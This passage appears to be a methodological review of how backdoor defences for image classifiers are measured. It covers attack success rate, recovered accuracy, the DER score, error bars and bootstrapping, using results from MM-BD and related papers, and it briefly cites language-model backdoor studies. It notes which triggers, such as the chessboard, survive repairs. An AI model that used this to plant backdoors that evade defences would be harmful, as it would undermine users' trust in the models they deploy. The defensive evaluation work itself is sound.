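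On CIFAR-10, this method reduced ASR to 1.69% for a blended trigger and 0.52% for WaNet, with clean accuracy around 92%. It did worse on BadNets, leaving ASR at 10.88%. In principle it suits the chessboard, because the trigger's many small changes must combine by the last layer into a shift large enough to change the model's prediction. But Iwahana and colleagues did not include a chessboard among their six attacks. They also poisoned 10% of the training data, so their results provide little evidence about backdoors planted with far fewer poisoned examples.

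## What should be measured, and how should it be averaged across attacks?

In the *MM-BD* mitigation experiments, NAD has an average ASR of 3.4% over all ten CIFAR-10 ensembles, and the combination of MM-BM and fine-pruning has an average of 12.3%. Without the two chessboard ensembles, the averages are 3.5% and 1.8%, and the ranking reverses. Both calculations are correct, but they give the chessboard trigger different weights, so choosing between them means deciding which attacks matter.

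### Three averages inside one figure

An overall ASR contains three averages. The first is the ASR of a single model $m$, written $\mathrm{ASR}_m$, which averages over that model's triggered test images. The second average runs over the $M_e$ models in ensemble $e$, and the third over the ensembles, each with a weight $w_e$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_e = \frac{1}{M_e}\sum_{m\in e}\mathrm{ASR}_m \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \sum_e w_e\,\mathrm{ASR}_e \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_e w_e = 1$$

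Averaging over images assumes that an attacker is equally likely to use any of them, and it can hide a backdoor that survives in one class. Suppose a repair removes an all-to-one backdoor for eight source classes but leaves it working on every dog image. The ASR is then 1,000 out of 9,000, or 11%, the same as for a backdoor that works on one image in nine from every class. Listing ASR by source class would distinguish the two cases.

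Averaging over models assumes that real attackers choose target classes and trigger positions roughly as the researchers did, which usually means at random.

Counting all the triggered images together, without the middle steps, would give the M setting nine times the weight, because it has nine times as many test images. For Neural Cleanse in *MM-BD*, the average over the ten ensembles is 42.6%. Pooling the images would raise this to 51.5%, assuming each ensemble has the same number of models, because Neural Cleanse did worse in the M setting.

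If the last step weights all triggers equally, the average depends on which triggers the researchers happened to include. *MM-BD* has two additive triggers, two pasted patches and one blend, so blending gets half the weight of either of the other embedding functions. Weighting the three functions equally lowers the chessboard's share from a fifth to a sixth, and the combination's average ASR from 12.3% to 10.6%.

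### The same results, summarised in several ways

The table below is calculated from the CIFAR-10 results that Wang and colleagues report. All figures are percentages except the number of ensembles that pass the paper's joint threshold, which is an ASR of at most 10% and an ACC of at least 87%. The worst trigger type is the one with the highest ASR, averaged over its S and M ensembles.

| Method | Mean ASR, ten ensembles | Mean ASR, no chessboard | Median ASR | Worst trigger type | Ensembles that pass | Mean ACC |
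|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.1 | 96.4 | 98.1 | Chessboard, 99.9 | 0 | 91.4 |
| Neural Cleanse | 42.6 | 43.5 | 39.0 | Unicolour, 74.6 | 0 | 86.1 |
| Fine-pruning | 71.0 | 78.2 | 73.6 | BadNet, 88.1 | 0 | 91.2 |
| NAD | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 | BadNet, 6.4 | 4 | 84.8 |
| MM-BM | 25.9 | 7.5 | 9.5 | Chessboard, 99.5 | 6 | 89.4 |
| MM-BM, then fine-pruning | 12.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | Chessboard, 54.2 | 8 | 90.1 |

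NAD has the lowest mean ASR and the lowest worst-case ASR. The combination has the lowest median ASR, passes in the most ensembles and keeps about five points more clean accuracy, but it used twice as many clean images.

The **mean** is the right summary for someone who expects each trigger about as often as its weight implies. For NAD and the combination, the weight at which the order changes is easy to find. Let $w$ be the chessboard's share of all attacks, with the other eight ensembles sharing the rest equally. The two defences have the same average ASR when

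$$3.1w + 3.51(1-w) = 54.15w + 1.84(1-w)$$

which gives $w \approx 0.032$. So NAD has the lower average ASR if more than about one attack in 31 uses a chessboard. The equal-weight average sets this share at one in five, and dropping the chessboard sets it at zero. Nobody knows the true share, but a user who thinks faint global triggers are at all likely should prefer NAD on ASR alone.

A mean ASR can also be unlike any of the individual results. MM-BM has a mean ASR of 25.9%, but its ASR is at most 12.2% in eight ensembles and above 99% in the other two. In the CIFAR-10 results of Iwahana and colleagues, fine-pruning has a mean ASR of 19.6% over six attacks, but it left BadNets at 100%, the blended trigger at 14% and the other four attacks at about 2% or less.

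The **worst case** suits a user whose attacker knows the defence, since such an attacker would choose the trigger that gets past it. But it ignores how the defence performs against every other attack. Fine-pruning has a lower worst-case ASR than MM-BM (88.1% against 99.5%), even though MM-BM left a much lower ASR in all eight ensembles without a chessboard. Adding a trigger to the test can raise the worst case but never lower it, so a low worst-case ASR covers only the triggers tested.

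The **median** has the opposite weakness. With ten ensembles, the four worst could rise to 100% ASR without changing it. This is why the combination has a better median than NAD even though it leaves more than half of the chessboard attacks' triggered images in the target class. Dunnett and colleagues compare 16 methods by their medians, but they also plot the full spread of results, which shows that three pruning methods with a low median ASR have a long tail of settings in which the attack still works.

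A **joint threshold** has the advantage that a very low ASR cannot make up for poor accuracy. It should apply to each of the $M$ models before any averaging:

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{\#\{m : \mathrm{ASR}_m \le 10\%\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{ACC}_m \ge 87\%\}}{M}$$

*MM-BD* reports only ensemble averages, so the counts in the table are a loose substitute for this pass rate. MM-BM fails on unicolour-S with an average ASR of 12.2%, but nine models at 6.6% and one at 62.6% would produce that average and almost exactly the reported spread. In that case, nine in ten attacks would meet the ASR limit even though the ensemble counts as a failure. Conversely, NAD passes on BadNet-S with an average of 8.8%, although the results vary too much for every model to be below 10%.

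The pass rates also depend on the cut-offs. If a user accepted 82% clean accuracy instead of 87%, NAD would pass in nine ensembles instead of four, one more than the combination. Researchers should therefore fix the cut-offs before they see the results, and preferably report the pass rate at two or three others.

### What happens to the images that leave the target class?

To find out, researchers can measure recovered accuracy, the share of triggered images given their true class:

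$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{\#\{x\in D_S : f(\tilde{x}) = y\}}{\#D_S}$$

Li and colleagues use the name source inference accuracy (SIA) for recovered accuracy, while Wang and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, call it poisoned sample accuracy (PACC). No source image belongs to the target class, so the model can assign a triggered image to the target class, its true class or another wrong class. The percentage assigned to another wrong class is 100% minus the sum of ASR and recovered accuracy.

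In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Li and colleagues, several repairs have a low attack success rate (ASR) but recover few images. One of the methods, MCR, looks for a model partway between the original and a fine-tuned copy. SIG is the striped trigger. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Repair | ACC | ASR | Recovered | Other wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | BNA | 89.7 | 5.9 | 80.6 | 13.5 |
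| Clean-label | NAD | 33.5 | 6.4 | 29.9 | 63.8 |
| Clean-label | ARGD | 23.6 | 5.8 | 23.5 | 70.7 |
| SIG | BNA | 87.2 | 1.6 | 33.6 | 64.9 |
| All-to-all, optimised to change few pixels | MCR | 88.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 90.0 |

For the clean-label attack, three repairs have almost the same ASR, but one recovers 81% of the triggered images and another recovers 23%. This difference is already visible in clean accuracy, because NAD and ARGD damaged the whole model.

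The last two rows are more troubling. Both repairs meet the *MM-BD* threshold, with an ASR below 2% and a clean accuracy above 87%, yet two thirds of the SIG images and nine tenths of the images in the all-to-all attack are still misclassified. MCR's recovered accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing among ten classes. An attacker who only wanted a car to miss a stop sign would still succeed, even if the car no longer mistook it for a speed-limit sign.

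Recovered accuracy can be low even when no part of the backdoor remains, because a strong pattern of stripes may make a picture hard to classify. Running a model with no backdoor on the same triggered images would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the trigger's effect on the picture, and would take less compute than training another attack.

Researchers rarely report recovered accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues found that, among the methods they surveyed, only the SAU paper reported it. In their own tests, SAU and FT-SAM had low median ASRs but still recovered images unreliably, and recovery was often worse than the ASR and loss of clean accuracy would suggest.

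The measure also helps catch mistakes, because ASR and recovered accuracy cannot add up to more than 100% on the same source-class images. In the 2023 comparison by Wang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse has a recovered accuracy of 83.85% and an ASR of 20.72% for the clean-label attack, which add up to 104.57%. Either one figure is wrong or the two come from different sets of images.

### The cost to a model with no backdoor

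A user who repairs every downloaded model will mostly repair models that nobody attacked, unless attacks are common. Clean accuracy on backdoored models does not measure how much accuracy repair removes from these unattacked models. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy each repair removed from a model with no backdoor and from models with an all-to-one BadNet attack. A dash means the study did not test the method this way.

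| Method | Li and colleagues, no backdoor | Li and colleagues, BadNet | Wang and colleagues (2023), no backdoor | Wang and colleagues (2023), BadNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 0.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| I-BAU | 6.8 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| ANP | 18.8 | 4.8 | – | – |
| ARGD | 3.4 | 4.3 | – | – |
| MCR | 0.4 | 3.7 | – | – |
| Fine-pruning | – | – | 0.8 | gained 0.2 |
| MM-BM | – | – | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| MMAC | – | – | 3.9 | 3.2 |

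ANP's loss was about four times as large on the clean model as on the BadNet models. NAD showed the reverse in both studies. A small loss on attacked models therefore does not guarantee a small loss on clean ones, and researchers need to measure both. Abad and colleagues list behaviour under benign conditions among the things that defence papers underreport.

Li and colleagues give no loss for Neural Cleanse or their own BNA on a clean model, because both methods repair a model only after detecting a backdoor. But a false alarm triggers an unnecessary repair, so the expected loss on a clean model is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the loss from that repair. The *MM-BD* detector raised 4 false alarms in 30 clean models, and at that rate MM-BM's loss of 2.7 points would average about 0.4 points. With the Neural Cleanse detector, which flagged 13 of the same 30 models, it would average 1.2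 points. Li and colleagues set their detection threshold differently, so their false-alarm rate may be lower.

### The defence effectiveness rating

Several papers combine ASR and clean accuracy into one score, the defence effectiveness rating (DER). *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), the paper that introduced FT-SAM, proposed it:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta\mathrm{ASR}) - \max(0,\Delta\mathrm{ACC}) + 1}{2}$$

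Both $\Delta$ terms are drops caused by the defence, as fractions between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that ASR fell from 100% to 0% with no loss of clean accuracy. A score of 0 means that ASR stayed the same while accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. Papers often multiply the score by 100. (Iwahana and colleagues print the formula with the two rates swapped and a bracket out of place, but their scores fit the original version.)

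The DER scale is easy to misread because a defence that does nothing scores 50. The model in the earlier example that classifies every picture as a frog scores 59.

A defence can get a respectable DER and still produce a model that most users would reject. In the FT-SAM paper, ABL, which trains a new model on the poisoned data, eliminated the SIG attack but classified only 48% of clean images correctly. Its DER was 81. NAD kept 92% clean accuracy against a whole-picture blend but left ASR at 55%, for a DER of 71. The paper also describes I-BAU as giving up clean accuracy, "as evidenced by a low DER", although I-BAU's average DER of 93.5 is the second highest in that comparison. Its average accuracy fell by three points, which lowered its DER by only 1.5 points.

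The best possible DER also depends on how well the attack worked before any defence. An all-to-all BadNets attack on TinyImageNet started with an ASR of only 27.8%, so even a perfect repair would score 64. FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 2.1% and scored 61. This limit is the same for every defence tested on the same attacks, but it makes averages over different sets of attacks hard to compare.

DER also excludes recovered accuracy and any gain in clean accuracy. MCR's result on the all-to-all attack above has a DER of 93.4 out of a possible 94.9, even though the repaired model misclassified 90% of the triggered images. The pruning method in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) raised average clean accuracy from 91.34% to 91.70%, but this gain did not increase its DER.

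DER's most important choice is to weight a point of ASR and a point of ACC equally, which would suit a user who receives as many triggered images as clean ones and minds both kinds of error equally. On the *MM-BD* averages, DER is 93.5 for NAD and 91.7 for the combination. But if one image in a thousand carries a trigger, then out of a million images NAD would misclassify about 52,500 more clean ones than the combination and prevent about 89 more successful attacks. NAD is then the better choice only if preventing one attack is worth about 590 more misclassified clean images. That could be reasonable for a face-recognition lock, but hardly for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

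Dunnett and colleagues avoid a combined score and adjust each rate for the accuracy the model started with:

$$\mathrm{ARR} = \frac{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{pre}}-\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{post}}}{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{pre}}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RDR} = \frac{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{pre}}-\mathrm{RA}_{\text{post}}}{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{pre}}}$$

The accuracy reduction ratio (ARR) is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses in the repair, and the recovery difference ratio (RDR) measures how far recovered accuracy falls short of the original. Zero is ideal for both. A loss of seven points gives an ARR of about 8% for a CIFAR-10 model that starts at 91%, and 12.5% for a TinyImageNet model that starts at 56%. These ratios make datasets easier to compare, and reporting them separately from ASR lets readers decide how to weigh each measure.

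### One headline number or the full table?

A single number has practical advantages. A user can install only one or a few defences, so they need a ranking. Dunnett and colleagues ran 122,236 experiments, and nobody can read that many results without a summary. Fixing the score in advance also makes it harder for researchers to pick the trigger or measure that favours their own method.

Adjustable defences also need a single goal for choosing their settings. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which tests a method for spotting triggered inputs, uses DER as a "comparable single number summary" and picks the setting that maximises it. This puts cautious and strict filters on the same terms. However, calculating DER requires the ASR, which a real defender cannot measure without the trigger. The score at the best setting is therefore closer to an upper limit than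 to what a user would get.

The same paper shows why a DER should be reported with its components. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, its best method for checking images as they arrive had an average DER of 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest rival. If neither method reduced clean accuracy, those scores would mean that ASR fell by 26 and 18 percentage points. Without the original ASR, a reader cannot tell whether these drops removed most of a weak attack's success or only a small part of a strong attack's.

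The argument for reporting the full table is that readers can calculate any summary from it but cannot reconstruct it from a summary. The table need not be long, since five triggers in two source-class settings, with ASR, ACC and recovered accuracy for each, make 30 numbers per defence. *BackdoorBench* (2024) has a much larger set of results, so it plots clean accuracy and recovered accuracy against ASR for each pair of attack and defence, and shows DER as a grid of coloured cells. The grid clearly shows that most defences score well on BadNets and that scores drop sharply on TinyImageNet, which a single average would obscure.

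The best headline figure for comparing defences across the five triggers is probably the pass rate for the worst trigger type, using limits on ASR, ACC and recovered accuracy that researchers set beforehand. This figure assumes a capable attacker, and a high score on one measure cannot offset a failure on another. Researchers should report it alongside the pass rates for the other four triggers and the accuracy lost on clean models. They should also publish a file with one row for each combination of model and defence, giving the trigger, the source and target classes, and all three rates before and after repair, so that readers can choose their own weights. For 300 backdoored models and five defences, the file would have 1,500 rows, which fits in an ordinary spreadsheet.

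## How should variation between attacks be reported?

*MM-BD* reports a remaining ASR of 55.2±40.1% after MM-BM and then fine-pruning were applied to the single-source chessboard attacks. The 40.1 could be the standard deviation, which measures how much the attacks differ from one another, or the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average. With ten models, the standard deviation is about three times the standard error, so a paper has to state which one it gives.

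### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose researchers run a defence on $n$ backdoored models and get attack success rates $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with mean $\bar a$. The standard deviation $s$ measures how far individual models lie from the mean. The standard error (SE) measures how far the mean is likely to lie from the true average, which is the one they would get by training endless further models in the same way:

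$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i}(a_i-\bar a)^2} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

Training more models doesn't make the attacks more alike, so the standard deviation stays roughly the same. But the standard error shrinks, halving with four times as many models.

A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true average. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, Miller (2024) gives the usual formula for large samples as $\bar a \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$ and recommends printing the standard error in brackets under each mean.

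The captions of the detection and mitigation tables in *MM-BD* don't define the ±, but it must be the standard deviation. If ±40.1 were the standard error for ten models, the standard deviation would be about 127 points, which is impossible for rates between 0% and 100%.

### A detection rate of 86.7±34.0

The *MM-BD* detector identified 86.7±34.0% of the models with a single-source chessboard, or 26 out of 30. Each model scores either 100% or 0%, and for yes-or-no results like these the mean $p$ determines the standard deviation:

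$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} = \sqrt{0.867 \times 0.133} = 0.340$$

The ±34.0 adds no information to the 86.7. Every detector in the table that found 26 of 30 models has the same ±34.0, regardless of trigger type.

The standard error, $34.0/\sqrt{30}$ or about 6.2 points, is more useful. It gives a 95% interval from 74.5% to 98.8%. This interval is approximate because it assumes that the average of 30 results follows a symmetrical bell curve, but when the measured rate is near 100%, the true rate can be further below it than above it. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 70% to 95%.

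The approximation fails for a perfect score. Wang and colleagues report 100.0±0.0% for their detector on the multiple-source single-pixel trigger, and the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a detector that finds 90% of such models in the long run would find all 30 in a test of this size about 4% of the time. Reporting the result as "30 of 30" is better because it doesn't suggest certainty.

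### An attack success rate of 55.2±40.1

For attack success rates, the standard deviation does carry information, because a repair can leave a backdoor working on any share of the images. It still has an upper limit. If $a$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, then $a^2 \le a$, so the variance (the square of the standard deviation) can't exceed $\bar a(1-\bar a)$. At a mean of 55.2%, the largest possible standard deviation is

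$$\sqrt{0.552 \times 0.448} = 0.497$$

or 49.7 points. This would require every model to have an ASR of exactly 0% or 100%. The reported 40.1 is fairly close to that limit, and well above the 28.9 points for rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

The two numbers also limit how many models can have an ASR between 20% and 80%. The mean of $a(1-a)$ over the models is $\bar a(1-\bar a) - s^2$, which is about 0.086 here. Each model in that range contributes at least 0.16 to the mean, so at most 54% of the models can be in it. (This calculation treats 40.1 as a standard deviation computed with $n$ rather than $n-1$, which is consistent with the detection figures.) The repair probably removed the backdoor from some models and left it working in others. For example, four models at 6% and six at 88% would give almost exactly the reported figures.

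The split is even clearer for fine-pruning alone, where the result on the same trigger was 31.9±44.1%. By the same calculation, at most 14% of the models can fall between 20% and 80%. Fine-pruning is therefore unlikely to weaken the backdoor in a single chessboard model by about two thirds, even though that is the average reduction.

If Wang and colleagues used ten models, the standard error of their 55.2% figure is $40.1/\sqrt{10}$, or 12.7 points. The standard deviation is uncertain in such a small sample, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.26, from Student's t distribution, instead of 1.96. The interval runs from about 27% to 84%. With 30 models, as in the detection table, it would run from 40% to 70%. The paper leaves the ensemble size unclear, and the interval is nearly twice as wide with ten models as with 30.

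Even the wider interval is rough, because an average follows a bell curve only when it includes many independent results, and ten results that are mostly very high or very low are too few. One more surviving backdoor would move the average by eight or nine points and change the standard deviation too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the normal approximation when there are more than 100 test items. *Position* (2025), another paper on language-model tests, sets the threshold at a few hundred and finds that the approximation also fails in small paired comparisons. Attack ensembles of ten or 30 models are smaller than both thresholds.

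A mean and standard deviation are sometimes an obviously poor summary of the results. In their 2023 comparison, Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 19.12±33.54% for MMAC against the chessboard on GTSRB, using five models. The t interval runs from −23% to 61%, although no ASR can be negative. One model at 86% and four at about 2% would produce these figures almost exactly. If that is what happened, reporting that one of five backdoors survived would be shorter and more informative.

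### Where the variation comes from

A single standard deviation can mix five sources of variation.

| Source | What differs | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack design | Target and source classes, trigger position or noise, poisoned images | Train models with different designs |
| Model training | Starting weights, order of the training images | Retrain the same design |
| Clean set | Which clean images the defender has | Repeat the defence with new clean images |
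| Defence | Random starting points, order of images in fine-tuning | Repeat the defence with the same clean images |
| Test set | Which images researchers use to measure ASR | Calculate from the number of images |

Researchers often change several sources of variation at once. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models, one random seed (the number that starts a random-number generator) controls the choice of poisoned examples, the starting weights and the order of the training data. Runs with different seeds therefore show the combined effect of all three, but not how much each contributes.

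That study also gives a reason to repeat every point in a sweep of attack strength. With one seed per setting, ASR jumped from 1.7% at 10 poisoned examples to 100% at 25. This could have been a sharp threshold or a gradual rise with large differences between seeds, so the researchers ran a finer sweep with several seeds.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of retraining image classifiers by running each of four CIFAR-10 attacks with five seeds, poisoning 5% of the data. Before any defence, ASR varied by less than 0.5 percentage points for BadNets, a blended trigger and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in a picture, but it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% for the warping attack WaNet. Switching to two other target classes changed ASR by less than one point for all four attacks.

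So a researcher who trains one WaNet model may get a strong attack or a mediocre one by chance. The other three attacks are steadier, but a defence can create variation, because attacks that look identical when undefended can respond quite differently to the same repair. The single-source chessboard models in *MM-BD* had an ASR of 99.9±0.1% before repair and 55.2±40.1% afterwards.

**Test-set error** is usually the smallest source. Miller's formula for yes-or-no outcomes also works for the images in one ASR measurement:

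$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of triggered images. At an ASR of 55%, the error is 1.6 points for the 1,000 images of a single-source attack and 0.5 points for the 9,000 images of a multiple-source attack. Both errors are negligible compared with a standard deviation of 40 points between models.

The exceptions are ensembles in which every model gives nearly the same result. After MM-BM and fine-pruning, single-source BadNet had an ASR of 1.2±0.5%. The test-set error at that rate is 0.34 points, which could account for about half of the variance, although a difference of half a point would rarely matter to a user.

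Researchers can badly underestimate the standard error if they pool the images from all models and treat each one as an independent result. Ten single-source chessboard models provide 10,000 triggered images, for which the formula gives a standard error of 0.5 points instead of 12.7. Images tested on the same model form a cluster because they share the effects of the repair on that model. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data and found that they were about three times the naive ones on a reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage. In the chessboard example, the ratio is 25. Researchers can avoid the problem by averaging within each model first and calculating the standard error from the ten averages.

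### Repeated runs of the same experiment

In their November 2025 review, Abad and colleagues tested how much results change when researchers repeat an experiment. They ran ten trials of each defence against BadNets on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18 and poisoning 0.5% of the data. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied greatly for more than half of them. They plotted the ten results for each defence as a distribution but did not give the individual values in the text.

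The phrase "ten independent trials" doesn't make clear whether each trial started from a newly trained backdoored model. Defences that work during training must have produced a new model in each trial, because training is part of the defence. For post-training repairs, the results could vary because of the attacks, the defences or both. The cause matters to users, who could rerun an erratic defence but can't choose the attack they face.

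Run-to-run variation could also explain some odd patterns in the same review. For CBD, a defence used during training, ASR on CIFAR-100 was 30%, 46%, 13% and 38% at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, averaged over several attacks and network designs. The poisoning rate might have caused these changes, but nobody can rule out chance without repeated runs at each rate.

Abad and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include repeated runs and report the standard deviation, the interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the results) or the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The coefficient of variation suits ASR poorly. After MM-BM and fine-pruning, single-source unicolour had an ASR of 1.2±2.6%, a coefficient of 217%, while the chessboard had 55.2±40.1%, a coefficient of 73%. By this measure the unicolour result is three times as variable,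 although the chessboard result is the one that should worry a user.

### More models or more repeats?

Repeating a defence on the same model is much cheaper than training another model, but repeats reduce only part of the error. Let $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviation between models and $\sigma_W$ the standard deviation between repeated runs on one model. With $n$ models and $R$ runs on each,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/R}{n}}$$

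Miller uses the same decomposition for language models that answer each question several times. With invented values of 30 points for $\sigma_B$ and 10 for $\sigma_W$, ten models with one run each give a standard error of 10.0 points. Running the defence five times on each model reduces it only to 9.6, whereas using 50 models with one run each reduces it to 4.5.

Most of the effort should therefore go into training more models. Two or three repeats per model are still worthwhile, because without them researchers can't estimate $\sigma_W$ and so can't tell an unreliable defence from a varied set of attacks. If each repeat uses new clean images, $\sigma_W$ will also include the effect of the clean set.

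### Comparing defences on the same models

When researchers run two defences on the same backdoored models, they should subtract one defence's ASR from the other's for each model and analyse the differences. Some backdoors are harder to remove than others, whatever the defence, and subtraction cancels much of that shared difficulty. In this invented example, the entries are ASR after repair, in per cent.

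| Model | Defence A | Defence B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 85 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 82 | 8 |
| 3 | 70 | 58 | 12 |
| 4 | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 50 | 42 | 8 |
| Standard error | 16.4 | 15.5 | 1.4 |

Defence B did better on all six models, by an average of 8 points. The standard error of the per-model differences is 1.4 points, and the 95% interval for B's advantage runs from 4.5 to 11.5 points. A reader given only the two means and their standard errors would combine the errors as $\sqrt{16.4^2+15.5^2}$, which is 22.6 points, and conclude that the difference could easily be chance.

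In general, if $r$ is the correlation between the two defences' results across models, Miller gives

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

Pairing helps when $r$ is positive. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends it generally, since the extra precision requires no extra work. *Position* adds that a negative correlation can make the paired interval wider. This could happen with backdoors if two defences rely on different weaknesses, so that each fails where the other succeeds, and the wider interval would then be the correct one.

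Pairing could also settle whether MM-BM's caps make fine-pruning worse on the single-source chessboard, where the average ASR was 31.9% without them and 55.2% with them. With ten models and no correlation between the results with and without caps, the standard error of the 23-point difference is 18.8 points, so the difference could well be due to chance. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 8.5 points, and the evidence against the caps would be fairly strong. Readers need the results for individual models, not just the averages, to calculate the correlation.

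For three or more defences, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test with a repeated-measures analysis of variance. This adjusts for the difficulty of each test item, then checks whether the systems still differ. With two systems, it gives the same answer as the paired test. In a backdoor comparison, the items would be the backdoored models. The method is a reasonable first check, but it doesn't solve the problem of small, all-or-nothing samples.

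### Bootstrapping within trigger types

The formulas above are awkward to apply to an average over five triggers and two source-class settings, and more so to a median or a pass rate. The bootstrap instead estimates uncertainty by resampling the existing results. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages over many items but accepts it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators, and a comparison across trigger types is such a case. With ten models in each ensemble, the bootstrap works as follows.

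1. From each ensemble, draw ten models at random with replacement, so that some models appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Look up the results of both defences for the models drawn.
3. Calculate each defence's overall score with the weights chosen beforehand, and subtract one score from the other.
4. Repeat these steps 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

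Drawing models within each ensemble keeps the balance of triggers fixed, so no resample contains 30 chessboard models and no BadNet ones. Using the same draw for both defences preserves the pairing. *DeciForm* (2026), a paper on decision models, uses this paired procedure, resampling users or groups of documents 10,000 times. Each of its systems had only one training seed, so the intervals apply only to those trained models. A backdoor study that trained one model per trigger and resampled test images would have the same limitation.

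The bootstrap can't make up for a small ensemble. For an average of ten results, its interval is typically about 18% narrower than the t interval, so it tends to overstate precision. It also can't produce an outcome missing from the data. If a defence removed the backdoor from all ten models, every resample would show complete success, even though a defence that fails on one attack in ten has a 35% chance of passing all ten tests.

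The bootstrap could also resample the trigger types. Tajalli and colleagues did something similar when they studied how well different measures of a backdoor's visibility agree. Each of their 2,000 resamples drew ten whole attacks with replacement and kept all the results for each attack drawn, because results from the same attack aren't independent. The intervals for two of their average correlations then included zero, which would not have happened if they had treated every result as independent.

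Resampling the five trigger types in *MM-BD* raises a different problem. Miller's framework assumes that test questions are a random sample from a much larger population, but Wang and colleagues deliberately chose their triggers from earlier papers. No formula can correct for this, so the interval should apply only to new attacks with the same five triggers.

Resampling the trigger types can still show how far a result depends on one trigger. For MM-BM followed by fine-pruning, the average ASR over the five types is 12.3%. About a third of resamples contain no chessboard trigger and average about 2%, while those that include it three times average 33%. The 95% range runs from under 2% to about 33%, but it does not estimate the likely range of ASR for unfamiliar triggers.

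### Plot every model

Each ensemble has only ten or 30 models, so a plot can show every result. A good plot has one column for each trigger and source-class setting, and one dot for each model at its ASR after repair. If repair removed the backdoor from some models and left it intact in others, the dots would form two clusters, near 0% and near 100%. A bar with a standard deviation would hide these clusters, and for the unicolour result of 1.2±2.6% the error bar would extend below zero.

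To compare two defences, researchers can place the dots for each side by side and connect those that belong to the same model. If nearly all the lines slope the same way, one defence is consistently better. If the lines cross, the defences fail on different attacks and might work well together. A second plot should show clean accuracy in the same way, because a repair may remove a backdoor only from the models it damages most.

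The text can give counts along with averages. Tajalli and colleagues retrained two attacks to check whether earlier results had been luck. They reported an ASR of at least 80% in all 15 runs of one attack and 13 of 15 runs of the other, with a lowest value of 71.5%. A similar report for a defence, using invented numbers, could read: "chessboard, one source class, ten models: mean ASR 55% (standard deviation 40, standard error 13); four models below 10%, six above 80%".

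## Do different studies agree about the same defence?

Averages can differ between studies as well as between attacks. After Neural Cleanse unlearning, the chessboard trigger still worked on 38.5% of images in *MM-BD* and on 63.7% in *Improved Activation Clipping*, the 2023 paper in which Wang and colleagues tested MMAC (the "MMAC paper" below). When Li and colleagues tested the same defence, the trigger worked on only 0.6%. All three tests used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with every class except the target as a source class. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis co-wrote all three papers.

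### One trigger, three sets of results

The table shows the chessboard results and the differences that might explain them. I have assumed that the MMAC paper counts clean images per class, as *MM-BD* does.

| | *MM-BD* | MMAC paper | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR before repair | 99.9% | 99.3% | 96.9% |
| ASR after Neural Cleanse | 38.5% | 63.7% | 0.6% |
| ASR after I-BAU | not tested | 3.2% | 19.7% |
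| ASR after NAD | 3.0% | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| Chessboard amplitude | 3/255 | 3/255 | 2/255 |
| Poisoned images | 2,000 | not stated | 900 |
| Clean images per class: Neural Cleanse | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Clean images per class: I-BAU | – | 100 | 100 |
| Clean images per class: NAD | 250 | 200 | 100 |
| Tuning of rival methods | none reported | none reported | tuned for "best" results |
| Trigger estimate for Neural Cleanse | patch, true target class given | patch, true target class given | official code, no details |
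| Number of attacks | 10 or 30 | not stated | 5 |

NAD left a low ASR in all three studies, but clean accuracy differed. It was about 81% in both of Wang and colleagues' papers and 88% in Li and colleagues' tests, even though Li and colleagues gave NAD the fewest clean images. I-BAU left an ASR 60 points lower than Neural Cleanse did in the MMAC paper, but 19 points higher in Li and colleagues' tests.

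### Which explanations hold up?

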